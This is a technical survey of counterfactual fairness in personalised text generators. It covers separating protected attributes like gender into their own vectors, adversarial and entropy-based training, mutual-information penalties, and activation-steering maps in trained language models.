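# Separating protected attributes inside text generators to make their output counterfactually fair

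## What counterfactual fairness asks of a text generator

A text generator is a model that produces text word by word, and a personalised one adapts the text to its reader. Shops and streaming services can use personalised generators to explain their recommendations. For example, one system picks a film, and the generator writes a few lines on why this viewer might like it. Counterfactual fairness is a standard that researchers first set for automated decisions, such as insurance prices, and later applied to text. Roughly, a system meets it if it would have treated a person just as well had that person belonged to a different group.

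Film recommendations show how a generator can fall short. In *COFFEE*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied a generator trained on Amazon reviews of films and television. They measured feature coverage, the number of distinct features of the film that each text mentions. Men's reviews had higher coverage than women's, and the generator reproduced the difference. A typical generated text mentioned five or six features, and texts for men mentioned about half a feature more, on average, than texts for women. The gap is small, but it leaves a woman deciding what to watch with slightly less information, possibly because other women wrote less detailed reviews.

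A protected attribute is a trait that should not make a person's treatment worse, and here it is gender. The generator represents each user as a vector, a list of numbers learned from the user's reviews. A quality measure, written Q, is a function that takes a text and returns a score for the property that should be equal across groups. Feature coverage is one possible choice of Q.

### The definition and its three steps

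Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave the standard its formal shape. Let $A$ be the protected attribute, $X$ the other things one can observe about a person, $U$ the background factors that nobody observes, and $\hat{Y}$ the prediction. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person whose attribute is $a$ and whose other observed traits are $x$,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

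for every outcome $y$ and every other value $a'$ that the attribute can take. What stands after the bar is the same on both sides, so both sides concern the same person, with the attribute and the history that this person really has. Only the subscript changes. It means "had the attribute been set to this value".

That phrase has no meaning without a structural causal model. Such a model consists of the background factors, the observed variables, and one function for each observed variable that computes it from its causes. Given the functions, one works out a counterfactual in three steps:

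1. Abduction: infer the background factors from what one has observed about the person.
2. Action: replace the equation for the attribute with the new value.
3. Prediction: run the remaining equations forward with the same background factors.

Kusner and colleagues use car insurance as an example. Aggressive driving ($U$) causes accidents and also makes people prefer red cars ($X$). Members of one race ($A$) also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose $X = A + U$, and take a driver with $A = 1$ and $X = 3$. Abduction gives $U = 2$, action sets $A$ to 0, and prediction gives $X = 2$. An insurer that prices on $X$ alone would have charged this driver a different premium if $A$ had been 0, so its pricing is unfair even though it doesn't use race. An insurer that prices on $X - A$ uses 2 in both cases and is fair. Leaving the attribute out of the inputs therefore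 doesn't guarantee fairness, and a system sometimes needs the attribute to cancel its influence.

Here the observations determine $U$ exactly. Usually they don't, so abduction gives a probability distribution over possible backgrounds, which is why the definition compares distributions.

### From a prediction to a text

Wang and colleagues adapt the definition to a generator that writes for user $u$ about item $i$. Let $Y_{A \leftarrow a'}$ be a text that the generator produces for this user with the attribute set to $a'$. The condition becomes

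$$P(Q(Y_{A \leftarrow a}) \mid u, i, a) = P(Q(Y_{A \leftarrow a'}) \mid u, i, a)$$

To check it for one woman and one film, sample many texts for her as she is and count the features in each. Then sample many more with her gender set to male and everything else about her unchanged, and count again. The two sets of counts should have the same distribution. (For training, Wang and colleagues settle for equal averages, which is weaker: a generator that always mentions two features and one that mentions none or four with equal odds have the same average.)

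Without Q, the condition would apply to the texts themselves, which would be too strict. Two texts can give equally good advice in different words, or even make different points, since a personalised generator is supposed to pick the points that matter to its reader. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with large language models in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They would like to compare the responses' conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone, but no general formula extracts those from free text. Instead, they use a reward model as Q, a model trained to rate answers as people would, and compare its scores.

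Training that ignores this distinction can make a model discard relevant information, as an earlier experiment shows. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had the language model GPT-2 continue a sentence about a friend who was either a baker or an accountant, a thousand times each. The continuations about bakers were more cheerful. One of the remedies they tried trains the model to make its internal representations of the two prompts more similar. If this pressure is strong enough, the model learns to ignore the occupation. Its output is then perfectly fair but not very useful, because text about a baker should sometimes mention baking. Their alternative passes both representations through a sentiment classifier and makes only the classifier's outputs similar.

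The choice of Q decides which differences count as unfair. Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, score each pair of answers by how similar they are in meaning and fail the model when similarity drops below a threshold. That makes sense for a factual question, but for film recommendations it would penalise a generator for praising the acting in one version and the plot in the other, even if both texts were equally informative. Wang and colleagues compared several candidates, including length, grammar and redundancy, and chose feature coverage, the only one that consistently tracked what human raters found informative, detailed and helpful.

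Even a well-chosen Q can miss problems. A generator with equal feature coverage can still take a condescending tone towards one group. It can also write bad texts for everybody, since a generator that never mentioned a single feature would satisfy the equation. Kusner and colleagues point out that the original definition has the same gap, because it does not require the predictor to be good.

### Why equal group averages are a different demand

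A simpler standard would compare the texts that real men and real women receive. Demographic parity, the best-known version, requires $P(\hat{Y} \mid A = 0) = P(\hat{Y} \mid A = 1)$. It can be checked by counting outputs, without a causal model. But it compares different people, who differ in more than the attribute.

Wang and colleagues give an example about a game controller. For Chadwick, who writes detailed reviews, the untreated generator produced three sentences about the remote, the gamepad and the console. For Noemi, who writes brief ones, it produced "the controller worked very well." On its own, this difference doesn't establish counterfactual unfairness, even though it resembles the gender gap. Noemi's text may be short because of her own habit of writing short reviews. Testing for counterfactual unfairness requires comparing her text with what the generator would have written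 for her as a man, rather than with what it wrote for Chadwick.

Averages can also hide unfairness. Suppose a generator gives half of all women two more features than they would get as men, and the other half two fewer. The group average doesn't change, yet every woman's text depends on her gender. Kusner and colleagues raise this objection even to causal standards that constrain only an average effect. Anyone who replies that the effects don't cancel out in this way must defend a claim about what individual women would have received as men.

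Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the two standards nearly coincide because any counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and a trivial change makes any algorithm that satisfies parity counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original definition of counterfactual fairness, replied with a counterexample in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. In it, a test score's mean and spread differ between two groups, and a predictor reports how many standard deviations each person stands above their own group's mean. This predictor satisfies parity by construction. But someone who stands two standard deviations above their own group's mean would, on average, have stood $2\rho$ standard deviations above the other group's mean, where $\rho$ is the correlation between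 a person's actual score and the score they would have had in the other group. People are therefore sure to keep their place only if $\rho = 1$, and no data can reveal $\rho$ because nobody is observed in both groups.

Counterfactual fairness and parity are therefore not equivalent in general. In the simplest causal set-ups, counterfactual fairness does imply parity. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this for women's admission rates at Berkeley, assuming that no hidden factor influences both sex and admission. Silva shows that this implication can fail too in more complex set-ups.

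### Swapping a word and swapping a person

If a text names the group, the counterfactual version is easy to make by swapping the group term. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, tested a classifier that flags toxic comments. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Their standard, counterfactual token fairness, requires the two scores to differ by no more than a small margin. Huang and colleagues applied the same swap to a generator's prompts, and Demir and colleagues still build their test pairs this way, changing only the demographic expression and keeping the template and content fixed.

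The three steps take little work here. The background is the rest of the prompt, which is visible and doesn't have to be inferred. One then changes "he" to "she" and runs the model again. This is easy because, as Huang and colleagues note, the causal graph describes the language model and leaves out the world that produced the data. The result therefore shows how changing a word affects the model's output, but not how the person's life, tastes or prompt would have differed.

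Swapping the identity term doesn't always produce a comparable sentence. "Christians go to church" becomes odd if only the first word changes. "That's so gay" is an insult and "That's so straight" isn't, so a good classifier should score them differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and try to exclude them from the comparison.

The method fails for the film generator because its input, a user ID and a film ID, contains no word to swap. The model turns each ID into a learned vector. Amazon's data do not record gender, so Wang and colleagues had to guess it from users' names to measure the gap. As training fits a user's vector to her reviews, it mixes her gender with her taste in films and her writing habits, and no single number in the vector stands for "female".

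Chatbots can also respond to indirect cues about who the user is. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, wrote matched conversations that ended in a request for five films. Some contained cues such as a mention of Kwanzaa or a question about playground games, but none stated who the user was. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child shifted the recommendations of all five models they tested, while cues suggesting a White user shifted none. Tests that name the group can miss this behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, rightly declined to guess on ambiguous questions that named the group, according to *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a benchmark that replaces the group's name with characteristics like having wrinkles.

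Changing "Tyrone" to another name in a prompt measures the effect of the name, and it would be a mistake to report the result as the effect of race, because other signals of race can change the answers differently. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this on 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label, and measured how each signal changed the answers. When the kind of signal was the same, the changes for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98. When the group was the same but the kind of signal differed, the correlation was only about 0.66. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals appeared to favour Black users and others to disadvantage them.

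### Erasing the attribute or keeping it apart

If one cannot edit the words, one can still change the representation in two ways. The first is to erase the attribute. If no trace of it remains, the generator cannot write worse texts because of it. Garg and colleagues do this in the simplest way, by replacing every identity word with the same neutral marker. The equivalent for a learned vector is to train the model until a classifier can no longer guess the user's gender from the vector. For chatbots, Yan and colleagues subtract the direction that a cue adds to the model's internal activations.

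Wang and colleagues object that removing every trace of gender from a vector also removes information about real preferences, which makes personalisation worse. Some requests also need the attribute. Demir and colleagues sort their prompts by whether the right answer should ignore the demographic information, depends on it, or may do either, and they train for equal treatment only on the first group. Erasure also leaves no attribute to swap, so Wang and colleagues could calculate their counterfactual measures only for models that still represented the attribute separately.

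The other way is to separate the attribute and keep it. The user's representation becomes a pair $[r_a, r_u]$, where $r_a$ is an attribute vector shared by all users of one group and $r_u$ is meant to hold everything else about the individual. The three steps then have counterparts inside the model: take $r_u$ as the person's background, replace $r_a$ with the other group's vector $r_{a'}$, and generate. Training can then close the gap in Q between the two versions while leaving the generator free to choose different content for them.

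The analogy needs some care because a vector called "the remainder" is not necessarily a person's causal background. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) carries out the steps formally on the vector of a text. One part of the vector stays fixed when the attribute changes, but the other remains random even after abduction, because observing a text under one value of the attribute gives no information about the noise for another value. This is the same problem as Silva's unobservable $\rho$, and the method handles it by returning the average of the possible counterfactual vectors.

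Separation also assumes that one can tell a difference in quality from a difference in taste. Women might prefer shorter explanations, and equal feature coverage would then remove something they want. Wang and colleagues have some evidence against this for their own Q, since male and female raters, analysed separately, both rated texts with more features as more informative, detailed and helpful. Other measures or attributes would need their own check.

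## Giving the protected attribute its own vector during training

Ordinary training mixes a user's gender with everything else in a single vector. A swap requires the pair $[r_a, r_u]$, so in the first of COFFEE's two stages, Wang and colleagues change the generator's input and add a second training goal. The second stage freezes the vectors and trains the generator to close the gap in quality.

### A slot for the attribute

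Every user has their own remainder $r_u$, but all women in the data share one attribute vector, $r_{female}$, so that vector can't store anything specific to one woman.

The same construction works for items. In the Yelp experiments, the protected attribute is a restaurant's price range, and each restaurant has a pair of vectors.

Wang and colleagues built the pair into two existing generators. One of them, PETER, is a small transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. Its input is a user token, an item token, and then the words of the text. COFFEE adds an attribute token at the start. The user, item and attribute tokens can use information from each other, while each word can use only what comes before it. Every word the model writes can therefore depend on the attribute vector, which has 512 numbers like the other tokens' vectors.

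NRT is an older, recurrent model. It writes one word at a time from a hidden state, which it updates after each word. The user's and item's vectors help set the initial state. COFFEE appends a 100-number attribute vector to the user's 300-number vector.

### Why the slot is not enough

Nothing so far keeps gender out of $r_u$. Training adjusts each woman's remainder to predict her reviews. If women's reviews mention fewer features on average, training can encode that difference in $r_{female}$ or shift every woman's remainder by the same amount.

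A simplified example shows why this matters. Suppose the number of features in a text is the sum of a contribution from $r_a$ and a contribution from $r_u$, and that men's texts average 6 features and women's 5.5. At least three kinds of model fit these averages equally well:

| | From $r_{male}$ | From $r_{female}$ | Average from men's $r_u$ | Average from women's $r_u$ | Change after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
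| Clean split | 0.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Gender hidden in $r_u$ | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Exaggerated $r_a$ | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5.5 | 2 |

If gender is encoded in the remainder instead of the attribute vector, swapping the vector changes nothing and the generator looks fair, even though the gap between men's and women's texts remains. If the attribute vector exaggerates the difference and the remainders compensate, the swap overstates the unfairness. The reviews alone aren't enough to distinguish these models.

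### Training against a discriminator

COFFEE therefore adds a discriminator, a classifier that predicts the user's attribute from $r_u$ while the rest of the model trains. It is a network of two layers with a hidden size of 512. Let $D(r_u, a)$ be the probability that it gives to the user's true attribute. The training objective, leaving aside the fairness constraint of the second stage, is

$$\min \; \mathcal{L}_{gen} + \lambda_D \log D(r_u, a)$$

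The generation loss $\mathcal{L}_{gen}$ is low when the model assigns high probability to the reviews people wrote. The other term, weighted by $\lambda_D$, is low when the discriminator assigns low probability to the correct answer.

Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the discriminator fixed, and update the generator and the vectors to lower the whole sum.
2. Hold the generator and the vectors fixed, and update the discriminator to raise $\log D(r_u, a)$, so that it predicts the attribute as well as it can.

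In the experiments each step lasted one epoch, a full pass over the training data, and the alternation went on until convergence.

Using gender still lowers the generation loss, because gender helps to predict reviews. Once the discriminator penalizes gender information in $r_u$, the easiest way for the model to keep using it is to store it in $r_a$. In the table above, only the clean split gives men and women remainders with the same average. With the other two, the discriminator could use the difference in averages to predict gender. Erasure methods can use the same kind of discriminator on the whole user vector, but they have no separate vector for the information.

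Wang and colleagues set $\lambda_D$ to 0.5 for Amazon video games and Yelp, but to 0 for Amazon films and television, which removes the discriminator's term from the objective. The film generator, the main example so far, therefore relied only on the separate slot to keep gender out of the remainder, and its training didn't rule out either of the two bad splits.

For the video games, Wang and colleagues measured the effect of a swap before any fairness training. The swap changed feature coverage by 2.68 on average, and by more than one feature for over 92% of users. They take this as a sign that the separation works. The result shows that the generator uses $r_a$, but an exaggerated attribute vector would also produce large changes, so it is weak evidence that $r_u$ is free of gender.

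### A wrong discriminator is not an uninformed one

Another weakness of the objective is easiest to see with two groups. A discriminator that has no information about the group gives each one a probability of 0.5, and $\log 0.5$ is about −0.7. If it gives the correct group a probability of only 0.01, the logarithm falls to about −4.6. The model can therefore keep lowering its loss after the discriminator does no better than chance, and it gains most when the discriminator is confidently wrong.

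But a classifier that calls every woman a man and every man a woman has found the attribute perfectly. One only has to reverse its answers. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, measure what a guess $h$ reveals about a binary attribute $A$ by

$$\left| P(h = 1 \mid A = 1) - P(h = 1 \mid A = 0) \right|$$

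This is 0 if the guess carries no information about $A$, and 1 if the guess is always right or always wrong.

In theory, training the discriminator solves the problem. If it reached its optimum after every small change to the vectors, it would immediately correct any reversed answers. Zhao and colleagues show that the average of $\log D$ would then equal $-H(A \mid r_u)$, where $H(A \mid r_u)$ is the uncertainty about the attribute that remains once $r_u$ is known. Minimising this average would therefore maximise that uncertainty, which is the right goal.

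COFFEE's discriminator, however, stays fixed for a whole epoch while the vectors change. Training could therefore move women's remainders into the region the discriminator classifies as men's, and men's into the region it classifies as women's. The discriminator would learn the new arrangement in the next epoch, and the exchange could start again. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, found this kind of cycling in a toy model with one weight each for the encoder (the part that produces the representation), the discriminator and a task predictor. With the predictor's weight fixed at zero, the other two weights circled the solution without reaching it.

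With three or more groups, as with Yelp's three price ranges, the loss can also give an informative prediction the same score as an uninformative one. Roy and Boddeti compare a discriminator that gives three groups probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50 with one that gives each group 0.33. If the true group is the first, both receive the same score, although only the even split is uninformative.

Their remedy is to change what the encoder minimises. Instead of lowering the probability of the right answer, it brings the discriminator's whole prediction close to the uniform distribution $U$, by minimising

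$$KL\left( D(r_u) \,\|\, U \right)$$

where $D(r_u)$ is the full list of predicted probabilities and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. With two groups this is lowest at 0.5 each and rises again if the discriminator becomes confidently wrong. It needs no extra network, and the encoder's step no longer needs to know the true label. In the toy model, the weights now settled on the solution.

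The results on real data are less clear. Roy and Boddeti used data about German bank customers to train a probe, a classifier fitted to a finished representation. It recovered gender with 72.7% accuracy after entropy training and 80.2% after the older kind of training. But *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) lists 80% for both methods on the same data, citing earlier papers. On US income data, the two papers agree that entropy training brings a gain of two or three percentage points. All these tests used tables or images, not text.

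Klein and Nabi also split the representation into two parts. Their variant of entropy training puts extra emphasis on groups that are easy to confuse, which helps when the attribute is one of many identities. For gender, their settings make the variant equivalent to ordinary entropy training.

### Penalising shared information directly

One could also skip the contest and penalise the dependence itself. Mutual information, $I(r_u; A) = H(A) - H(A \mid r_u)$, measures how much knowing the remainder reduces the uncertainty about the attribute. It is zero only if the two are independent, and a reversed discriminator can't lower it. Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida (2021), in *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations*, train a text encoder with the loss

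$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{task} + \lambda \, I(Z; A)$$

where $Z$ is the encoder's output and plays the role of the remainder.

Nobody can calculate $I(Z; A)$ exactly for a large neural network. A discriminator gives only a lower bound, which is $H(A)$ minus the discriminator's average loss. Adversarial training lowers this bound, but the true value can stay the same, particularly if the discriminator is weak. The discriminator's loss also has no upper limit, so training can degenerate when $\lambda$ is large.

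An upper bound is safer, because lowering it far enough must lower the true value too. One such bound, called vCLUB, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(Z,A)}[\log p(A \mid Z)] - \mathbb{E}_{Z}\mathbb{E}_{A}[\log p(A \mid Z)]$$

The left-hand average uses real pairs of text and attribute, and the right-hand one pairs texts with attributes at random. If the encoding contains no information about the attribute, the two are equal. In practice, a trained classifier must estimate the true probabilities $p(A \mid Z)$. Colombo and colleagues add a correction for the classifier's errors, but estimating it requires training another network. They acknowledge that the result may then no longer be a strict upper bound and call it a surrogate.

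This method has been tested on generated text, unlike most of the alternatives to COFFEE's discriminator. Colombo and colleagues used it to rewrite restaurant reviews with a different sentiment and to generate reviews for different kinds of restaurant. They tested it with a protected attribute, race, only when classifying tweets. In the rewriting task, stronger separation made the style easier to change but preserved less of the original content. If the same trade-off held in a film generator, separating the protected attribute more fully would leave a remainder that contained less information about what the user likes.

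### Separating with prompts

With a language model that already exists, one can ask for the two parts in words. Qian, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Biased Representations*, put each sentence into two prompts. One asks whether the sentence contains any explicit or implicit information related to race, gender, religion or other biases, and requests a one-word answer. The other asks for the core aspect that matters to the task, such as hatred, also in one word. They don't use the answers. They take the model's internal vector at the point where it would answer, which gives a sensitive vector $z_s$ and a task vector $z_t$. The training loss is

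$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \mathcal{L}_t(z_t, y) + \lambda_t \, \hat{I}(z_s; z_t)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the error in predicting the label $y$ and $\hat{I}$ is an estimate of the mutual information between the two vectors. A small network produces the estimate by learning to score real pairs higher than shuffled ones. Any imperfect network gives too low a value, so this has the same weakness as a discriminator.

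The method needs no attribute label for each sentence, but it depends on hand-written prompts, which may not suit other subjects. It also evidently left much of the task information in the sensitive vector, which was supposed to hold the bias. With the language model BERT, a classifier that used only the sensitive vector detected hate speech with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 88.8, against 89.3 for one that used only the task vector.

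Qian and colleagues tested six models of up to 3 billion parameters on hate speech and sentiment classification. To measure fairness, they replaced words for gender, race, religion and place in the test sentences and measured how much the F1 score changed. Even without the method, the change was less than one point. With the method, it was smaller in nine of the twelve comparisons and larger in three, so the evidence for a fairness benefit is modest. A text generator would also need a way to generate text from the two vectors. Each sentence produces its own $z_s$, so there is no shared vector for "female" to swap in.

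### Autoencoders and a code for what overlaps

An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and learns to reconstruct the input from that code. This suits attribute swaps because you can change part of the code before decoding it. *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer* (John, 2018) uses an autoencoder to separate a sentence's style from its content, without needing pairs of sentences with the same content in two styles. The decoder then combines the content with a different style, much as COFFEE combines the rest of a user's representation with a different attribute vector.

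In a variational autoencoder, the encoder produces a probability distribution over codes $z$ for each input $x$. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{VAE} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[-\log p(x \mid z)] + KL\left( q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z) \right)$$

The reconstruction term penalises codes from which the decoder can't recover the input. The KL term keeps the codes close to a simple distribution $p(z)$, usually a normal one. Neither term assigns the attribute to a particular part of the code, so fairness methods add further penalties.

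All of these methods work less well when the attribute is related to information the model needs. If the two coincide, as Zhao and colleagues point out, no representation can keep one and hide the other. Usually they overlap in part, as gender and taste in films may, and a strict penalty on the remainder then reduces personalisation somewhat, as erasure does.

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CAD-VAE*, give the overlap a place of its own. Their autoencoder has a code $z_T$ for the target (the property that the model has to predict), $z_A$ for the protected attribute, $z_R$ for information that the two share, and $z_X$ for everything else. The encoder minimises

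$$\mathcal{L}_{VAE} + \mathcal{L}_T + \mathcal{L}_A + \lambda_{CMI}\mathcal{L}_{CMI} + \mathcal{L}_{TC} + \lambda_{LRI}\mathcal{L}_{LRI}$$

The added terms do the following:

- $\mathcal{L}_T$ and $\mathcal{L}_A$ are the errors of two classifiers, which predict the target from $z_T$ and $z_R$ and the attribute from $z_A$ and $z_R$.
- $\mathcal{L}_{CMI}$ keeps each kind of information out of the wrong code. Two opposing classifiers predict the target from $z_A$ and the attribute from $z_T$, and the encoder makes their predictions as uncertain as possible. This is entropy training again, so it doesn't reward confidently wrong answers.
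- $\mathcal{L}_{TC}$ penalises statistical dependence within the code and needs a discriminator of its own.
- $\mathcal{L}_{LRI}$ stops $z_R$ from absorbing everything about the target and the attribute, which would leave $z_T$ and $z_A$ empty.

The method requires training four classifiers and a discriminator, and tuning two weights. It also requires a label for the target. Photographs of faces come with labels such as "smiling", but a recommendation text has no single label of this kind.

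Ma and colleagues tested the method only on images, including with the image encoder of CLIP, a model that links pictures with text. In an artificial test where digits were strongly correlated with their colours (a 95% colour bias), the method reached 86.7% accuracy, against 80.7% for the best of the five rivals. On faces, they could swap the attribute code alone or together with the shared code. Swapping both also added make-up to women and moustaches to men. Somebody therefore has to decide whether a shared code belongs to the person or to the attribute. COFFEE has only two vectors and leaves that decision to training.

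### Why training uses attribute labels

COFFEE needs each user's group label to choose the attribute vector and to train the discriminator. Privacy rules often make these labels hard to get, so a method that could find the attribute without them would be useful. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can do this for arbitrary data without further assumptions.

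If two independent traits of reviewers, formality $f$ and enthusiasm $e$, both follow the standard normal distribution, then so do $(f + e)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f - e)/\sqrt{2}$. These new traits are also independent, but each mixes formality with enthusiasm. A model built on them can generate exactly the same reviews as a model built on the original traits, so one can't determine from any number of reviews which pair is right. The theorem extends this to two or more independent continuous factors, for which there are infinitely many such mixtures.

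Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real data may have structure that favours the right answer. To see how far this helps, they trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to tell good runs from bad ones without labels. When they took settings that did well on one data set and one measure of separation and applied them to another data set and measure, the settings matched or beat a random choice only 54.9% of the time.

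*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) concludes that learning disentangled representations requires explicit supervision, implicit supervision or built-in assumptions. Attribute labels are explicit supervision, while *BATED* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses something closer to implicit supervision. A variational autoencoder splits the output of a pretrained language model into a fair part and a biased part. Instead of attribute labels for the training data, a second model, deliberately trained to be biased, guides what goes into the biased part. Li and colleagues report better overall results than earlier methods for seven language models on three tasks. The method requires an extra model, and the separation depends on which biases that model has learned.

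Wang and colleagues guessed users' genders from their names, so they trained COFFEE only on users whose names their software could confidently classify as male or female. This excluded users with ambiguous or unfamiliar names. If the software mistook a woman for a man, she received $r_{male}$, and any correction had to go into her $r_u$. The discriminator would have treated "male" as the right answer for that $r_u$.

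## Separating the attribute inside an already trained language model

Wang and colleagues trained COFFEE's generators themselves, so they could build in a vector for gender. A large language model usually comes already trained, without a dedicated gender vector. But it computes a vector for every word it reads or writes, called its activation $h$, and a probe can often predict from this vector whether the text is about a man or a woman. One can therefore freeze the model, collect activations from texts with gender labels, and learn a function that turns a "female" activation into a "male" one. Having the model continue writing from the changed activation then performs an attribute swap.

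Most tests of this idea use Bias in Bios, a set of about 400,000 short biographies from the web, each labelled with a gender and one of 28 occupations. The gender label describes the person in the biography, whereas a personalised generator would need the gender of its reader. The same mathematics applies to both, but the results may not carry over, because a biography usually reveals gender through its pronouns, while a reader's gender may be much harder to detect.

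### Moving one group onto the other

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, studied affine maps, which multiply an activation by a matrix and add a vector. They looked for the map that gives the two groups the same mean while changing the source group's activations as little as possible, measured by squared distance. Equal means matter because no linear classifier can then tell the groups apart better than a constant guess. The solution is a simple shift, known as mean matching:

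$$h' = h + (\mu_t - \mu_s)$$

Here $\mu_s$ is the mean activation of the source group (e.g. women) and $\mu_t$ is the mean activation of the target group (e.g. men). Other researchers had already steered models with such shifts, but had not proved that the shifts were optimal in any sense.

The groups can also differ in spread. Their covariance matrices, $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_t$, describe how widely the activations vary in each direction. Singh and colleagues' other map, MiMiC (for "minimally modified counterfactuals"), matches both mean and covariance, again with the least possible change:

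$$h' = \mu_t + W(h - \mu_s), \qquad W = \Sigma_s^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\,\Sigma_t\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_s^{-1/2}$$

In one dimension, $W$ is the target group's standard deviation divided by the source group's. Suppose the source group has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the target group has mean −1 and standard deviation 2. Mean matching subtracts 3 from every source value, so a value of 3 becomes 0. But 3 was one standard deviation above the source mean, and 0 is only half a standard deviation above the target mean. MiMiC maps 3 to $-1 + 2 \times (3 - 2) = 1$, which is one standard deviation above the target mean.

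If both groups follow normal distributions, MiMiC also solves a transport problem by moving the source group onto the target group with the smallest total squared distance. This result is about populations, and the data don't show that the person at 3 would have been at 1. In effect, MiMiC assumes that people keep their relative position, which in one dimension means setting Silva's unobservable $\rho$ to 1.

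Singh and colleagues tested both maps by moving the activations of men's biographies onto women's and then training a classifier to predict occupation. For each occupation, they calculated the difference between the shares of men and women the classifier identified correctly. The table shows the root mean square of these differences over all occupations.

| Model | No change | Mean matching | MiMiC |
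|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 |

MiMiC lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points, so these results favor it over mean matching. However, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, found the opposite order when they trained the occupation classifier on the original activations and then froze it. With BERT, MiMiC left a gap of 0.154 and had 74.0% accuracy, compared with 0.109 and 78.2% for mean matching. The order was the same with two other models.

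A likely reason is that a classifier trained after the move can adapt to the new activations, while a frozen one works well only if they resemble those it was trained on. The layers of a frozen language model can't adapt either, so the test with the frozen classifier is more relevant to a swap inside a generator.

### Deciding which activations to move

Both maps move only the source group's activations, so applying them requires first identifying those activations. Singh and colleagues trained a small classifier to do this, and it recognised gender with 96.8% accuracy.

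A reflection makes this step unnecessary. It mirrors every activation across the boundary halfway between the groups, so each group's activations land among the other's. In the example, with two groups of equal size, the midpoint is 0.5 and the reflection takes 3 to −2. This differs from both earlier answers because a reflection reverses the scale. Both 3 and −2 are further from the midpoint than the averages of their respective groups. An activation that marks someone as female more strongly than most women's would become one that marks them as male more strongly than most men's.

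Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that a reflection of this kind, after suitable rescaling, is the smallest affine change that reverses the linear relation between activations and label. When they used the reflection to make an image generator draw motorcycles in place of horses, it worked, but it also made prompts for motorcycles produce horses.

Their own method, MidSteer, works in one direction only. Rescale the activations so that they have mean zero and the same spread in every direction, and let $v_s$ and $v_t$ be their covariances with the source label and the target label. MidSteer then changes each rescaled activation $x$ to

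$$x' = x + \frac{v_s \cdot x}{|v_s|^2}\,(v_t - v_s)$$

It measures how much of $x$ lies along the source direction and puts the same amount along the target direction. On prompts that asked for a motorcycle, the score for how well the picture matched "motorcycle" stayed at 70.7, whereas the reflection had lowered it to about 53.

For gender, MidSteer can improve on the reflection only if some texts are about neither a man nor a woman. If every text is about one or the other, then $v_t = -v_s$ and the formula reduces to the reflection. That isn't necessarily a problem for testing counterfactual fairness, since one usually wants to swap both groups anyway.

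Gaintseva and colleagues' main experiments concern objects, toxicity and violence, so they give no direct evidence about protected attributes. In one experiment, the researchers tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. The switch reduced the toxicity score on harmful prompts from 0.371 to 0.281, a larger drop than the reflection produced, but left the helpfulness score unchanged at 0.117.

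### Comparing swapped activations with rewritten texts

A gender classifier may assign the intended gender to a swapped activation even when that activation is very different from the one the model would have computed for a rewritten text. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* compares the two kinds of activation directly, using another affine method and BERT's vectors.

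With two groups, the method splits the vector into a component $x_\parallel$ along the line between the group means and a component $x_\perp$ that holds everything else. It keeps $x_\perp$ and replaces the other component with a prediction:

$$x'_\parallel = W_t\, x_\perp + b_t$$

The weights $W_t$ and $b_t$ come from a linear regression on texts from the target group. Two women's texts that differ only in $x_\parallel$ therefore get the same male counterpart, which is the average of the possible counterparts.

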